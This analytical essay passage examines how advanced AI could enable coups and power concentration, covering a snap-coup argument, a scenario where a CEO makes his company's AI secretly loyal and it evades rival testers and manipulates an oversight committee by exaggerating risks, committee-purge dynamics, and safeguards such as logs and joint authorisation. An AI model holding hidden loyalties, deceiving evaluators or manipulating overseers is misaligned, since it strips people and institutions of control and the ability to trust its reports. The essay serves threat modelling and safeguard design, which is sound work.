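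Someone seizing power would not need AI to replace every human supporter. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over what soldiers expect each other to do. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way. He thinks a coup could also succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Training AI to stay neutral when people dispute who is in charge therefore favours whoever moves first.

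### The sudden coup

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert views on advanced AI, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) report that some experts expect the first state to build superintelligence to dominate all the others. Amadori and colleagues warn that such a state might not remain stable internally, especially if it is a democracy. Whoever controlled the AI, perhaps an engineer or a hacker whom nobody had chosen, could overturn any political or military authority in a "snap coup".

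Suppose the head of a government laboratory refused to hand over a superintelligent AI. The AI could defeat troops sent by the president, and the head of the laboratory could ignore a law passed by Congress. On this view, it hardly matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship wins the race, because elections and courts would survive only as long as the person in command allowed it.

One reply is that overwhelming force is not the same as political control. The United States had far stronger forces than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still struggled to establish stable governments there. But the United States needed local people to run those countries. A commander would no longer have this problem once his AI could do that work.

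The sudden-coup argument is strongest when one person already has complete control of a superintelligent AI. It is weaker at explaining how one person would get that control, since different people usually hold the weights, hardware and credentials. The argument should also worry anyone who hopes to keep command, because if one engineer could stage a coup, another could too. The new commander would have to secure the AI against everybody else who had worked on it, and for that he would need trustworthy colleagues or an AI that he already trusted completely.

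### A chief executive's quiet takeover

In AI Futures Project's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI programmers by July 2027. He fears that the government will push him aside, so he decides to make the company's AI secretly loyal to him.

| Stage | Whose cooperation he needs | Who could have stopped him |
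|---|---|---|
| July 2027: he plans with an AI that nobody monitors | Colleagues who let him use it | Directors or security staff |
| August 2027: he gets wider access to company systems | A few submissive employees who accept his cover story | Those employees, or anyone whose approval they had to seek |
| Late 2027: the president sets up an Oversight Committee | Members who trust the AI's advice | Members who sought advice elsewhere |
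| Early 2028: the government folds rival projects into OpenBrain | The president and the committee | Either of them, by listening to his rivals |
| Late 2028: the AI spreads through government and the armed forces | Officers who accept software it has written | The Pentagon, if its checks had found the hidden flaws |

A politician with close ties to the chief executive then wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive replaces the other advisers with his own people and ends up like a Japanese shogun, ruling behind an emperor with no real power.

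In the story, no other person knowingly helps OpenBrain's chief executive take command. He discusses his plan only with an AI, whereas Khrushchev had to recruit colleagues who might have given him away. The chief executive still depends on other people, but they don't know what they are helping him do. Unlike supporters in selectorate theory, they therefore can't ask for anything in return. Their support is fragile, because all of them would stop helping if they learned the truth.

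The best opportunity to stop him comes in August 2027. If one of the employees had refused, or company rules had required a second approval from another team, he would have had to recruit an accomplice or give up. Anyone who refused later would have had to overcome an AI already working for him. The rival chief executives correctly suspect him, and the government lets them test OpenBrain's AI with their own. The tests find nothing because his AI is much more capable than theirs, and officials dismiss the remaining complaints as envy.

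The AI Futures Project reaches this result by assuming that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what goals it has. The project admits some tension between these two assumptions. It also assumes that OpenBrain keeps a lead of three to six months over its American rivals and that OpenBrain's chief executive is hungry for power. Members of the team put the probability of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and the wide range suggests how uncertain they are. The probability is higher if it includes takeovers by small groups.

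Davidson told AXRP that a real chief executive who tried to make an AI secretly loyal to him would face several obstacles. Employees and outside testers might discover the loyalty, perhaps years later if somebody had kept a copy of the model. The executive also could not be certain that the AI was loyal rather than pretending. The AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty might deter people from trying. Davidson is less hopeful, because a company that already considered its AI safe enough to sell would not necessarily trust it less after making it loyal. He accepts, though, that a company worried about being deceived would hesitate to put its AI into the armed forces.

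A president, by contrast, can demand obedient AI openly, but the public and other politicians can then see what he is doing and oppose it at each step.

### The Oversight Committee in "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has two endings. In one, AI escapes human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI in time, and OpenBrain's chief executive is only one member of the committee that takes charge. The president also uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. He needs officials to enforce this and companies to comply, so Congress, the courts and the companies have a chance to object.

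Once superintelligent AI obeys the committee, the members need hardly anyone except each other, and the winning coalition (W) shrinks to a majority of the committee. The AI Futures Project itself calls this extreme concentration of power an undesirable part of the ending.

Suppose the committee has ten members and the AI carries out whatever a majority decides, including expelling a member. Each member wants above all to stay on the committee, and otherwise wants to share power with as few people as possible. A committee of two would be stable, since neither member has a majority alone. In a committee of three, two members could expel the third and then be safe. A committee of four would be stable, because expelling someone takes three votes and the three who voted for it would know that one of them was next. By the same reasoning, a committee of five, six or seven would shrink to four, while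 a committee of eight would be stable. The ten members would therefore expel two and stop.

Only the fear of being expelled next protects the remaining eight, and a small change in the rules can remove that protection. If the chair had a casting vote, a committee of two would no longer be stable, because the chair could expel the other member. The stable sizes would then be one, three and seven, and the committee of ten would shrink to seven. In an ordinary government, the expelled members could look for support in the army or among voters. Here the AI would do the army's work, and voters would have no way to stop it.

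In the quiet-takeover story, the committee also meets and votes, but the AI secretly obeys one member. When some of the others consider taking more power, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. A member would find it very hard to tell which of the two kinds of committee she was on.

### Why a commander might still need people

Physical work is likely to be the last kind of work AI can do without human help. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it says robots need significant technical progress before they match people at every task. Until then, people will have to repair the power lines and build and guard the robot factories, and they can refuse.

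This protects a country better against a lasting dictatorship than against a coup. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so a commander might need only enough machines to hold the capital and the data centres. But he would then have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with it. A commander who automated his army before the economy could face the same problem, at least for a while.

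A country might also buy its AI from several companies. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems that interact in complicated ways, and he thinks it might be very hard for one company to ensure it could control them all. Other contractors would examine the designs, and security officers would already be looking for foreign sabotage. But if the suppliers all used the same lab's AI to design their products, that lab might be able to influence all of those products.

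Forethought warns that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, which gives insiders a personal reason to resist. An ally who expects this should either refuse to help or demand a reward in advance, and the worked example on entrenchment showed how quickly the required reward can grow. The AI Futures Project mentions Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

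Supporters may be unable to prevent their replacement even if they foresee it. The commander could replace people a few at a time, and those who remained might each hope to be the exception. Staff could threaten to leave, but that threat weakens as AI takes over more of their work. If the AI's loyalty were secret, they might not realise that anyone was about to exclude them.

AI could also help the commander's opponents. Directors could use it to examine company records, employees to find out who shared their concerns, and legislators to understand what a lab was doing. But Davidson points out that good advice doesn't give them control. If the government owns the robots, its opponents can't install their own AI on them. An AI adviser would help most before the robots entered service, while opponents could still influence how developers trained the robots. The adviser would also have to be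 nearly as capable as the commander's AI. Wide access to the previous version would offer little protection if the newest one could defeat every copy of it.

### Closing every way back

A commander has to do more than win one confrontation, because others may still regain control. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, study how legitimate authorities could lose practical control of the computers that run AI. They call this loss capture only if no independent path remains to restore control. A path is independent if those who have taken control can't block any part of it, including the staff, the electricity and the system for checking whose orders are genuine.

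Sahoo and Shenk worked by hand through a small model of five AI agents with different permissions. No single agent could defeat a lawful order to stop, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations could. The model leaves out human politics, and Sahoo and Shenk do not claim that it predicts a coup. Officials, officers and operators would still have to decide whether to obey, because "political power is not stored in a data centre". The model's main lesson, that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery, also applies to people.

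Suppose there are three ways to take command back from the head of a lab. The board could dismiss him, a supplier could shut down the computers, or the government could seize them. Each way needs two gatekeepers to cooperate, so he can block it by winning over either one.

| | Separate gatekeepers | Some overlap | One gatekeeper in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Directors, security chief | Directors, security chief | Directors, security chief |
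| Shutdown | Cloud provider, power company | Cloud provider, security chief | Cloud provider, security chief |
| Seizure | Government, army | Government, cloud provider | Government, security chief |
| Fewest gatekeepers he must win over | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that he blocks all three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 10.1% |

The last row assumes that each gatekeeper has a 10% chance of siding with him and decides independently. Every column has three ways to remove him, but he is about fifteen times as likely to block all three when each depends on the security chief. His true chances of blocking them would be higher if the gatekeepers were friends, held the same shares or feared the same person.

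The smallest group that can block every path is in effect the commander's W during the window. AI could shrink this group without replacing any gatekeepers. If the directors, the cloud provider and the government all used the lab's own AI to check whether an order was genuine, that AI would become their common gatekeeper, and whoever controlled it could block all three. Keeping one method that the AI cannot reach, such as a switch that a person has to turn by hand, might be more useful than adding another committee.

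### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Sharing access to the best AI would stop one person from having an adviser that nobody else could match. Forethought wants directors, many employees, auditors and legislators from different parties to get the same access to AI strategists as the chief executive or the head of state. It makes an exception for military AI, which it says several government bodies should supervise but few people should use. Each additional user might leak the AI or misuse it, but Forethought still considers exclusive control by one actor the worst arrangement.

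Labs could also keep a log of how people use AI and have several people review it. The reviewers would catch some plots that no single conversation reveals, though lobbying for a coup can look much like ordinary lobbying. A log is useful only if the reviewers understand it and can report what they find to someone with the power to act. The OpenAI employees who reportedly saw the danger before the Hugging Face attack lacked that power.

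Joint authorisation would require several people to approve a large training run, a change to the AI or an order to a large group of weapons. Forethought adds that different human teams should control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all of it. These rules are meant to keep W above one. Under such a rule, OpenBrain's chief executive would have needed accomplices, and AI Futures Project partly attributes his success to the company's poor security. Companies dislike such rules because they slow the work down. Concern about delay also led to the Atomic Energy Commission losing custody of its bombs.

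The AI itself could refuse to help anyone seize power, get around security or weaken a board's oversight of executives, if its written instructions forbade it. An AI soldier that rejected illegal orders would restore part of the check that human soldiers provide. But somebody has to decide what the AI should do when the law is unclear, or when two courts disagree, as they did over Anthropic. If the AI deferred to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it relied on its own judgement, its makers would have to get that judgement right, and an AI that nobody could overrule would be very hard to correct. Forethought has no complete answer, but recommends testing the instructions against as many strange cases as possible.

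Each of these measures depends on somebody enforcing it during the window, when the person it restrains may be at his most powerful. A chief executive could cancel the auditors' access, appoint friendly reviewers or order staff to rewrite the AI's instructions. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that some, such as a supplier's terms of service, need another party's consent to change. That consent is formally required, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over two such terms.

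Forethought's other replies are better. Some leaders would never plan a coup but might take an easy opportunity for one, and even imperfect safeguards could prevent that opportunity. People also have more reason to agree on limits while nobody knows who will win. A chief executive who might lose the race has good reason to want strong limits on the winner, but he may no longer want them once he is clearly ahead.

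The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than keeping AI from developing harmful aims of its own. It recommends early transparency, and it wants tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, including the chief executive, in place before AI can conceal its goals. Ideally, no person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system. These measures would protect the government from the company but do much less to protect the country from a president who controlled the inspectors.

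How people can repeal a safeguard matters as much as what it requires. A rule that two people must approve any change to the AI offers little protection if the chief executive can abolish the rule alone. Giving one of the two approvals to an outside body would make the rule harder to abolish, but only if that body held a key or password needed to make the change, rather than just a legal right to object.
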